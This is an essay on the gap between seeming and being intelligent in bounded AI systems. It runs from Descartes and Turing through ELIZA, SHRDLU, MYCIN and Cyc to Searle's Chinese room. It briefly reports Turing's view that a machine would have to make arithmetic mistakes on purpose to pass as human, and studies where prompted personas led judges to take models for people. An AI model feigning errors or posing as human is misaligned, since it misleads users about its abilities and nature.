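# Pretending to be intelligent and being intelligent: whether the difference matters for AI that works only within limits

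## The question and its first statements, from Descartes to Turing

A computer system such as a chatbot, a program that reads medical scans or a self-driving car may answer as an intelligent being would over some range of tasks, then fail abruptly outside that range. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether such a machine is intelligent within its range or only pretends to be. For engineers, regulators and users, the more practical question is whether it matters what produces the answers if the system works where they use it.

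### A table and an algorithm

Two programs can multiply whole numbers from 1 to 100 by different methods. One uses a lookup table, a stored list of the products of all 10,000 possible pairs, and finds the answer there. The other does long multiplication digit by digit, as children learn it at school. A tester who tries all 10,000 pairs will find that the programs agree on every one, so no further check of answers within that range can tell them apart.

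Then the tester types 101 × 7. The algorithm returns 707. The table has no entry for this product, so the table program's response depends on a programming detail that nobody had reason to think about. Suppose the products are stored in one long list, with the product of *a* and *b* at position 100 × (*a* − 1) + *b*. For 101 × 7, the program looks for position 10,007, which is past the end of the list, and stops with an error. For 7 × 101, it looks for position 701, which holds the product of 8 and 1. It therefore returns 8, as quickly as it returned the earlier correct answers.

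A system's bounded region is the set of inputs on which it performs well, and outside which its performance is poor or unknown. The table's bounded region is the pairs from 1 to 100. Generalisation means performing correctly on cases that the system did not meet in its training or design, and here only the algorithm generalises. The table is brittle. It fails sharply just past the edge of its region, and for 7 × 101 it does so without warning. Algorithms have limits too. A multiplication routine that keeps only the last 32 binary digits of a result returns 0 for 65,536 × 65,536, but those numbers are far larger than any a shopkeeper would type.

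The example separates three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the system behaves well where somebody tested it, and both programs do. The second is whether it would behave well elsewhere, and only the algorithm would. The third is whether it understands anything, such as what a number is or why carrying works. Few people would say that either program does, so even very wide generalisation does not settle whether a system understands.

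Whether the difference matters depends on the user. A shop that never sells more than 100 of anything, at whole-number prices no higher than 100, can use the multiplication table forever and lose nothing. But its owner needs to know that the table stops at 100, and to notice if a price rises above that.

The table "pretends" to multiply in the sense that its correct answers lead a user to expect an ability it lacks. The word does not imply deceit, since the programmer need not have meant to fool anyone and the program has no intentions. This mismatch is easy to expose in multiplication, because everybody knows which number to try after 100. The question first arose about conversation and conduct, where there is no such obvious next case to try.

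### Descartes and the universal instrument

Descartes, in *Discourse on the method* (1637), treats the living body as a machine made by God and far better arranged than any automaton that people make. In Part V he asks how anyone could tell a mechanical copy from the real creature. He thinks no one could do so with an ape, because the ape itself is only a machine, but that two tests would distinguish a copy of a human being from a real one.

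One is speech. Descartes allows that a machine might utter words, even words that fit what someone does to it. For example, it might ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out that it is hurt when touched in another. This is in effect a small lookup table. But he denies that a machine could arrange words in enough different ways to reply to whatever people say in its presence, as even the dullest human being can.

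The other test covers actions of every kind. Such machines might do many things as well as any of us, or better, but they would "without doubt, fail in certain others". These failures would show that the machines had been acting all along from "the disposition of their organs" and without knowledge. Descartes is confident of this because he thinks reason is "an universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a bodily organ needs "a particular arrangement for each particular action". A machine that could handle every situation in life would need more arrangements than anyone could fit into it. He calls such a machine "morally impossible", which then meant impossible in practice, though not a contradiction.

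Descartes concludes that excelling at one task is no evidence of a mind. A clock made of wheels and weights measures time more accurately than we can. Some animals outdo us at certain tasks but show no skill at all in others, and Descartes takes this unevenness as proof that they have no reason at all. He argues that if their successes came from a mind, they would have more reason than we do and would beat us at everything.

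Descartes can fairly infer from a performer's abrupt failure just outside its range that something narrower than general reason produced its successes within it. The tester draws the same conclusion about the multiplication table. The further conclusion that the performer has no reason at all is weaker, because it requires the premise that reason comes whole or not at all. Descartes had a motive for holding that premise, since he wanted to keep the immortal human soul apart from the souls of beasts, but human ability is uneven too. His argument also assumes that each arrangement of a mechanism serves one kind of act, which was a fair description of the clocks and automata of 1637 but does not fit digital computers.

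### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, argued that people held the old view of machines because they had seen thousands of them, each built "for a very limited purpose" and useless for a slightly different one. He attributed these limits largely to small storage. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, provided someone gives it the right programme, so a single mechanism can serve any number of purposes. A follower of Descartes might answer that somebody still has to write a new programme for each purpose, and that the "particular arrangements" have only moved from the organs into the instructions. Turing proposed to get round this by building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it.

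Turing opened his paper with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it, because settling it by the ordinary use of the words would, he said, amount to taking a Gallup poll. He substituted a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides voice and appearance, and the questions can reach almost any field of human activity. Turing chose conversation as the test for much the same reason that Descartes had chosen it as the thing no machine could manage, which is that the questioner can take it in any direction.

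Turing also made a forecast, which people often mistake for the pass mark; *Who are you?* (2026), a study of machine imitation, distinguishes the two. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so it would fool at least three interrogators in ten. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without being contradicted.

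Playing the game well can mean hiding an ability. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing later says that a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. He also grants that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that it loses the game. For this reason Jack Copeland, in his introduction to the paper (2004), denies that Turing was defining thought. On Copeland's reading, success in the game is arguably enough to show thinking, but failure shows nothing. He uses the same reading to answer the objection that a machine could pass by using an astronomically large lookup table of conversations. The possibility of such a machine would refute a definition, Copeland argues,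 but a practical test only has to work in the actual world, where nobody can build one.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised the objection that bears most directly on pretence. He said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. A machine that merely signalled feeling would be "an easy contrivance". Turing gave two replies. The first is that if only the thinker can know that it is thinking, then nobody can know that other people think either, and we rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". This reply is the weaker one because we may reasonably credit other people with minds on the grounds that their bodies and brains are like ours, and this reason does not apply to a computer.

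His second reply is that examiners already use a two-party version of the game, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagines one for a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Each question, like 101 × 7, moves a step further from anything the candidate could have prepared. In a good viva, the examiner searches for the edge of the bounded region. The answers are evidence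 of how the candidate will do on unrehearsed questions, though Jefferson could still say that the viva doesn't test for feeling.

In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952) took the argument to BBC radio. Turing's fellow speakers were the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and Jefferson. Turing now described the test plainly: the machine "has to try and pretend to be a man", and it must convince a good part of a jury who are not experts on machines. He declined to define thinking and, so as not to beg the question, preferred the label "Grade A" for a machine that passed.

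Turing meant pretending to be human, and the word "pretend" doesn't settle whether a machine could keep that up without thinking. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that in the broadcast Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. She adds that he thought it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, which is much more cautious than his forecast for five minutes with an average interrogator.

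### The test in practice

Programs used tricks to seem intelligent before they were competent. In the 2010s, a program called Eugene Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would attribute its gaps to youth and poor English. The press reported that it had passed the Turing test, a claim IEEE Spectrum rejects. The persona lowered what judges expected of the program without improving its abilities.

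Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of human writing, did much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the game with three parties, as Turing had described it. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators guessing at random would choose the machine 50 per cent of the time.

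| System | Instructed to play a character | Share of games in which interrogators took it for the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA (a simple program from 1966) | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who knew internet culture and wrote in slang. GPT-4.5 beat the real people it played against when it used this character, and LLaMa-3.1 did about as well as they did, but both models lost most of their games without it. Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the models can show human tone, humour and fallibility "if given the right prompts". The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Dolan (2026) reported it in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*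 as the first empirical evidence of a modern system passing the Turing test.

By the standard of Turing's forecast, this is a clear success, about twenty-five years late. He predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, and those facing GPT-4.5 in character were right 27 per cent of the time. But five minutes with an average interrogator is not a hard test, since ELIZA, which did little more than turn people's remarks back into questions, came within seven points of Turing's threshold. Interrogators facing it were right only 77 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen also compared their machines with chance and with the people in the other chat window. They did not include the man-and-woman game, so they could not make Turing's own comparison, which was with how often a man fools the interrogator in that game.

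Researchers have since mostly tested how far the result extends. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, whose language and culture the researchers expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the preregistered pass criterion, that judges should do no better than chance, but this standard is lenient with so few games. The study's figures give a 95 per cent interval for right minus wrong verdicts of roughly −30 to +36 percentage points, so judges who could spot the machine two times in three might easily have produced the same result.

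The choice of judge matters as much as the number of games. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) had models imitate one particular person. Strangers picked the imitations at least as often as the person's real replies, while acquaintances picked the real replies most often. There were only five strangers and seven acquaintances, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but it is what one would expect if passing depends on what the judge knows to look for.

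When a judge cannot tell machine from human, the two may be alike, or the judge may have missed a difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these cases. They showed 3,824 people a short story about deception, irony or misunderstanding, with one human and one machine answer to a question about it, and asked each person to judge once which was which. People found GPT-5 much harder to spot than GPT-4. On a scale where 0 is guessing, their sensitivity when picking out the machine's answer was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When they had to pick out the human answer, it was 1.10 for pairs with GPT-4 and 0.27 for pairs with GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks when it judged the GPT-5 pairs, and a simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors sorted the same answers with 92.5 per cent accuracy.

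GPT-5's answers did differ from human ones, then, but people missed the difference. They kept treating length as a sign of the machine, which had worked for GPT-4 but no longer worked for GPT-5. The experiment used single written answers, whereas Turing's interrogator could ask further questions. Nobody told the models to pass as human, and a model told to do so might hide these differences better. Still, the experiment shows that detection is only loosely tied to intelligence. Zhao and colleagues kept only human and machine answers that scored as correct. GPT-5's answers were distinguishable mostly by their dense punctuation and lack of typing errors, neither of which shows whether it understood the story.

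Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, concludes that there are many Turing-like tests, with different rules and judges, and that no single one is "the" Turing test. He divides the judges into the credulous, who chat amiably and accept the answers they get, and the incredulous, who know what to look for and press hard. He thinks language models have won over the general public but not gained general acceptance among sceptical experts. Still, he agrees with Turing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a machine to be intelligent, because our view of the machine determines how we treat it.

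This can mislead someone who relies on the machine. Casual conversation is itself a bounded region, and a system that does well in it has shown behavioural competence there, meaning that it gives suitable outputs by whatever process. The user then trusts it on matters of fact, which is a different region. Rapaport, for example, searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and the AI-written summary at the top of the page described Grier as an actor, a comedian and an associate professor of science and technology policy at George Washington University. Rapaport was rather impressed until he checked and found that the summary had combined two people named David Alan Grier.

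## Programs that worked in small worlds and failed outside them, 1966 to 1990

ELIZA, the oldest program in the San Diego test, was built for casual conversation and contained no information about any subject. Over the next two decades researchers built programs that did contain such information, first about toy blocks and then about infections. We know how each program produced its answers, so we can also say where and why the answers stopped being good.

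### ELIZA

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that runs on a script, a file of rules for one kind of conversation. His best-known script imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their remarks back to them.

ELIZA scans the user's sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a list of about fifty keywords. As it goes, it swaps the pronouns, so that "I" becomes "you" and "my" becomes "your". The highest-ranked keyword determines the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA can ask who in particular the user is thinking of. Weizenbaum, not ELIZA, recognized that people who say "everybody" usually have somebody specific in mind, and he set the ranks accordingly.

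ELIZA then compares the sentence with a series of templates for the chosen keyword. By now, "You are very helpful" has become "I are very helpful". One template matches "I are" followed by any words, and its rule adds those words to a stock opening to give "What makes you think I am very helpful". ELIZA never examines "very helpful" and would copy any other words in the same way. The next time this template matches, ELIZA uses the next reply on its list, so it seldom repeats itself.

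If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or draws on a small memory of earlier sentences. The program stores a reworded copy of a sentence in this memory whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later, after saying that her father is afraid of everybody, she types only "Bullies". ELIZA's reply, the most perceptive line in the conversation, asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program took this reply from memory because "Bullies" contains no keyword.

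Weizenbaum printed ELIZA's script with his paper, which makes it easy to find inputs that show that ELIZA doesn't understand them. "Computer" has rank 50, far above any other subject, so "My mother died at her computer" would get the reply "Do computers worry you". "My landlord evicted a mother of five" gets "Tell me more about your family" because it contains "my" and, later, a family word. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Winograd (1974) gave the example "I am therefore I think", to which ELIZA can answer "How long have you been therefore you think".

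Users often missed such failures because the therapist's role excused them. Weizenbaum observed that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The user supplies the understanding that the program lacks, and the illusion fails only when the user has too much to explain away. Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

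Weizenbaum thought that the proper test of understanding was whether a listener could "draw valid conclusions" from what he heard, and that keeping a conversation going proved little. ELIZA could not pass this test because it discarded almost everything the user typed. If a man said he was unmarried and then complained about his wife, the program would not detect the contradiction. Weizenbaum later argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. ELIZA had enough to keep some people talking but too little to advise them.

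### SHRDLU

SHRDLU, which Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, could draw valid conclusions, but only about a simulated table that held blocks, pyramids and a box. The user typed commands and questions in English, and a simulated robot arm moved the objects on a screen.

SHRDLU kept a list of facts, such as that block B1 is red and supports pyramid B2, and procedures for acting on them. To clear the top of a block, it removed whatever it found there and checked again until nothing was left. One goal could require others. To grasp a block while holding something else, the program first had to put the other object down, which meant finding a free space and moving the hand there. SHRDLU recorded these nested goals and answered "why?" by giving the goal one level up. In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user asks why it picked up a pyramid and keeps asking why. The answers run from getting rid of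 the pyramid, through clearing a cube and building a stack, to "because you asked me to".

SHRDLU had a world model, an internal representation of how a domain works that supports correct answers to new questions about it. In the dialogue, the user tells SHRDLU that he owns every block that isn't red, but nothing that supports a pyramid. He then asks whether he owns the box, and the program answers no, because there is a pyramid in it. He also defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU can then recognise steeples and build one. Within its world, the program generalised to sentences and arrangements that its author had not listed in advance.

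When SHRDLU met the word "steeple" before anyone had defined it, it stopped and reported that it didn't know the word. It had no such check for a familiar word whose meaning went beyond its simulated table. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made this point in 1977 with the word "own". He argued that SHRDLU could consult its records to tell what the user owned but did not understand what owning is. It could not, for instance, look for a receipt or treat a request to move someone else's box differently from a request to move its own.

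Winograd told an audience in 1974 that translating a newspaper would require building in all the varied knowledge that a reader brings to it, so he had picked "a tiny bit of the world" instead. Three features of his method depended on this restriction.

In SHRDLU, the meanings of words were small programs that Terry Winograd had written for a simulated table of blocks. "Pick up" meant grasp and lift when it applied to one block, and put away in the box when it applied to all of them. Other senses, such as picking up a telephone or a child from school, would each have needed new code that worked with the rest of the program. SHRDLU could settle many ambiguities by checking the scene. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, but only one fit the objects' positions.

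Above all, Winograd's program had complete information about what was where. Ordinary language leaves out most of the relevant facts. In an example Winograd borrowed from Eugene Charniak, who worked on children's stories, Janie shakes her piggy bank, takes the nickel and goes to the store. Every reader knows that the nickel came out of the bank, though this is never stated. Charniak's solution was a rule that, after any mention of a piggy bank, checked the next few sentences for money. A realistic story would activate many such rules at once, and Winograd expected their interactions to cause many difficulties. He complained of the "brittleness" of current systems, which "can't bend at all without breaking" and might fail completely over one mistyped word or one missing fact.

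### MYCIN

One way around the problem was to choose a small world where people needed help. In the early 1970s a group at Stanford began building MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often must start treating these patients before the laboratory has identified the organism.

MYCIN stored its knowledge as if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and about 450 by the end. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives an example. If an organism's identity is not yet certain, and it is rod-shaped, stains gram-negative in a standard test and grows in air, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. MYCIN worked backwards through its rules. To identify an organism, it found the rules with conclusions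 about identity, then tried to establish whether their conditions held, either through further rules or by asking the doctor.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplied it by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition. If the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.6 certain that the organism grows in air, the rule contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a second rule then supports the same conclusion with 0.5, it removes half of the remaining doubt, for a total of 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. MYCIN abandoned a rule if the certainty of any condition was 0.2 or lower.

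For evidence *e* in favour of a hypothesis *h*, the factor is roughly (P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)), so evidence that raised a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 would have a factor of 0.5. But *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the builders' 1984 book on the project, concedes that the numbers were not really probabilities, because the experts who supplied them had mixed the likelihood of an infection with the danger of leaving it untreated.

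*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, including at least one each of the tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial forms. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

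| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
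| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored higher than every human prescriber, although its lead over the best Stanford specialist was only two ratings out of 80. It also prescribed fewer drugs than the doctors who had treated the patients. They had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN above the specialists, but they are good evidence that it prescribed about as well as they did.

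### The cholera patient

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing more. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills through fluid loss from severe diarrhoea, which needs immediate treatment.

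The advice follows from what MYCIN could represent. It had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. It could match a drug to a bacterium, but could not take into account whether the patient would live long enough for the drug to work. A session began with the statement that the user had "a patient who may have an infection", as *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records, and no rule tested whether the case was of the kind MYCIN's builders had in mind. Certainty factors did not help, because they weighed the evidence only for hypotheses on MYCIN's list. One of these could score highly even if the list left out what mattered.

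Like SHRDLU, MYCIN could detect unfamiliar words. Given the name of a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, it replied "unrecognized response". But it could fail when familiar words described a situation that made no sense. McCarthy once told it that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that the program accepted this.

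McCarthy called such programs brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers planned and usually don't recognise their own limitations. He did not think this made MYCIN useless. A doctor would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. In his draft *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), he argued that until programs have some common sense, a person has to use his own to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation. Nobody tested whether doctors would do this reliably with MYCIN, because it never went into routine use. The computers it needed were expensive, it knew only a narrow field, and it asked 50 or 60 questions per patient.

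### Dreyfus on micro-worlds

Researchers at MIT called a domain like SHRDLU's table a micro-world, and they meant it as a starting point. The *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, an application to the American defence research agency, has headings on more powerful problem-solving with SHRDLU, vision outside the blocks world and understanding stories.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1979 edition of his book *What Computers Can't Do* that adding more micro-worlds could not produce the common background that everyday life depends on. He had attacked AI research since 1965, when he remarked that by its standards the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. The worlds of business and the theatre, he argued, are elaborations of everyday life that take the rest of it for granted, rather than self-contained pieces that together make it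 up. To understand a purchase, one has to know what people want, what a promise is and why theft is wrong. The blocks world is self-contained only because its designer removed everything of that kind, and other worlds built the same way would lack it too.

Dreyfus took Simon's example of ownership further. He said that even if SHRDLU could check receipts, it would not understand owning unless it also understood that it could not own anything itself, because it was not part of the community that gives ownership its meaning.

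Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the MIT laboratory, had already admitted in 1970 that almost every statement about a micro-world would be false of the real world, but they argued that science often begins with such simplifications. Physicists learned about motion by ignoring friction and added it back later. Dreyfus answered that this works when the simplified system obeys the same laws as the full one. Physicists could add friction as one more force, but no one had shown that everyday understanding could be built up by adding parts in this way.

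Events favoured Dreyfus on the narrow question of micro-worlds. Nobody extended SHRDLU step by step into a program that could discuss ordinary life, and Winograd himself came to share many of Dreyfus's doubts, which he set out in a 1986 book with Fernando Flores. The large language models that now converse on almost any subject were not developed from micro-worlds either. They learned from writing about the whole of human life at once. But Dreyfus also held that everyday understanding depends on having a body, human needs and a human upbringing. Language models have none of these, yet they answer ordinary questions about purchases, promises and theft very well. His defenders can say that the models get their competence from the writing of people who did have bodies, or that this competence is not genuine understanding. Neither reply removes the evidence against his prediction that a machine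 without a human life could not behave competently outside narrow domains.

### Lenat and Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist trained at Stanford, agreed with McCarthy that programs were brittle because they lacked knowledge that everybody shares. One of his favourite examples was a program for diagnosing skin diseases. If a user described a rusty car and entered its spots as reddish-brown, the program would diagnose measles. Another was a program that approved a loan to a teenager who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years. A person who meets something unexpected can fall back on more general knowledge, such as the fact that cars don't catch diseases, or look for an analogy in a distant field. An expert system could do neither, so it kept applying its rules.

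In 1984 Lenat started a project, Cyc, to supply the missing knowledge. It employed people to write down, in a logical language, the things that encyclopedias leave out because readers already know them. In 1986 he estimated that the work would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected that in the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to start learning mostly by reading.

Critics doubted that a list of facts could capture common sense. Dreyfus held that much of common sense is skill, like knowing how close to stand to someone in conversation, and that a longer list makes it harder to find the facts that matter in a given situation. Lenat replied that Cyc divided its knowledge into contexts so that it didn't have to search everything at once. He also pointed out that nobody had yet tried to write the knowledge down on the necessary scale, so nobody could say that it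 would fail.

Lenat's approach had a long and fair test. By 2017 Cyc held some 24 million rules and assertions, about a hundred times the original estimate, which counted only rules. It found uses in business and government, but it did not become the general learner that Lenat had planned. Language models acquired a comparable breadth of everyday knowledge from text, and they are much less brittle than the earlier programs. A current model asked about a cholera patient, for example, will put replacing lost fluids first. This supports Lenat's view that failures like MYCIN's came from missing everyday knowledge, but not his plan to enter that knowledge by hand. The same models still sometimes fail on problems for which they can state every relevant fact, so missing knowledge cannot be the only cause of brittleness.

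### What the good results could not reveal

MYCIN's evaluation was careful, blinded and deliberately hard, but it did not reveal the failure McCarthy found in the program's advice on cholera, because all ten patients had meningitis. With a thousand more meningitis cases, Yu and colleagues could have measured MYCIN's 65 per cent much more precisely, but none of those cases would have tested that advice. McCarthy found the failure with a single input, which he chose by considering what the program could not represent. He could do that because MYCIN's builders had written its rules in terms that people could read.

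## Searle's Chinese room: simulating understanding and having it, 1980 to 2026

McCarthy found a case that MYCIN handled badly, which showed that the program did not grasp its patients' situation. The philosopher John Searle, of the University of California, Berkeley, imagined a program without such failures, one whose answers nobody could tell from a person's. He argued that it would still understand nothing.

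### The argument

Searle used as his example the programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. The programs relied on "scripts", stored descriptions of what normally happens in a setting such as a restaurant. If a story described a man who received a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, a program could answer that he had not eaten it, though the story didn't include this detail.

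In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of AI. Weak AI treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind, and he did not object to it. Strong AI holds that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program also explains how people understand.

To test strong AI, Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match symbols by shape alone and choose which ones to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that to the people outside his Chinese answers are as good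 as a native speaker's and as good as his own answers in English, even though he understands none of the Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run a program for Chinese without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
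3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Step 1 spells out what strong AI claims, and step 2 rests on the thought experiment. In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument to explain why step 2 holds. Programs are purely formal, meaning they operate on symbols by shape (syntax). Minds have contents, meaning their thoughts are about something (semantics). Syntax alone is not enough for semantics, so no program is enough, by itself, for a mind.

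The man lacks intentionality in Chinese. Intentionality is the feature of some mental states that makes them about things in the world, and the term has no special connection with intending to do something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and the weather makes it true or false. A vague anxiety may not be about anything. The printed word "rain" is also about the weather, but only because readers take it that way, and Searle thinks the same holds for every symbol in a computer. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals", the machine prints "4", but only the user knows that the mark stands for a number.

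Searle accepted that machines could think, because he thought brains were machines. He also thought other materials might produce understanding, perhaps in Martians. He considered this a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But he claimed that running a program could never be sufficient for understanding, whatever ran it.

### Three replies and Searle's answers

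Searle had already presented the argument at several universities, and he published the common replies with his answers. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

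This answer is weaker than it looks, because something inside a person can do what the person cannot. Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, which he thinks depends on parts of the mind that solve equations the catcher could not. The philosopher David Cole considered an unrestricted conversation with the room. If someone asked in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers would not be Searle's. The same program might also converse in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and deny in Korean that it knew any Chinese. Cole concludes that any mind behind the Chinese answers would be distinct from Searle's, so Searle's failure to understand them doesn't rule out that something else does. But Cole has not shown that such a mind exists. The only evidence for one is the good answers, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are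 enough.

Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is, and propose giving it a body with a camera, arms and legs. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply gives up strong AI's main claim, because they add causal connections with the world to the program. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the example shows only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of connection between a robot and the world, and that other kinds might still work.

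In the brain-simulator reply, a program reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responded by replacing the computer with a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and having the man open and close the valves according to the rules. He said neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes would copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

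Here the argument depends less on what the man knows about himself and more on the feeling that plumbing cannot understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland used a parallel in 1990 to show why such feelings are unreliable. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. The person would keep talking exactly as before. If Searle is right, at some point the words would stop meaning anything to the speaker, though no listener could tell when. Searle could accept this consequence, but he never identified the property of brain cells that the chips would lack.

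### Storms, sums and diamonds

Searle thought his opponents confused simulating a process, which reproduces its pattern, with duplicating it. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to "leave us all drenched", he wrote, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Searle is right that a simulation need not have the properties of what it simulates, but some simulations do. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) collects examples. A scale model of a scale model of the Statue of Liberty is itself a scale model of the statue. When a computer simulates adding 2 and 3, the result really is 5. A program that simulates a composer writes real music, whatever its quality. Likewise, an opponent beaten by a simulated chess player has really lost the game, and a program that imitates a mathematician and writes a valid proof has proved the theorem.

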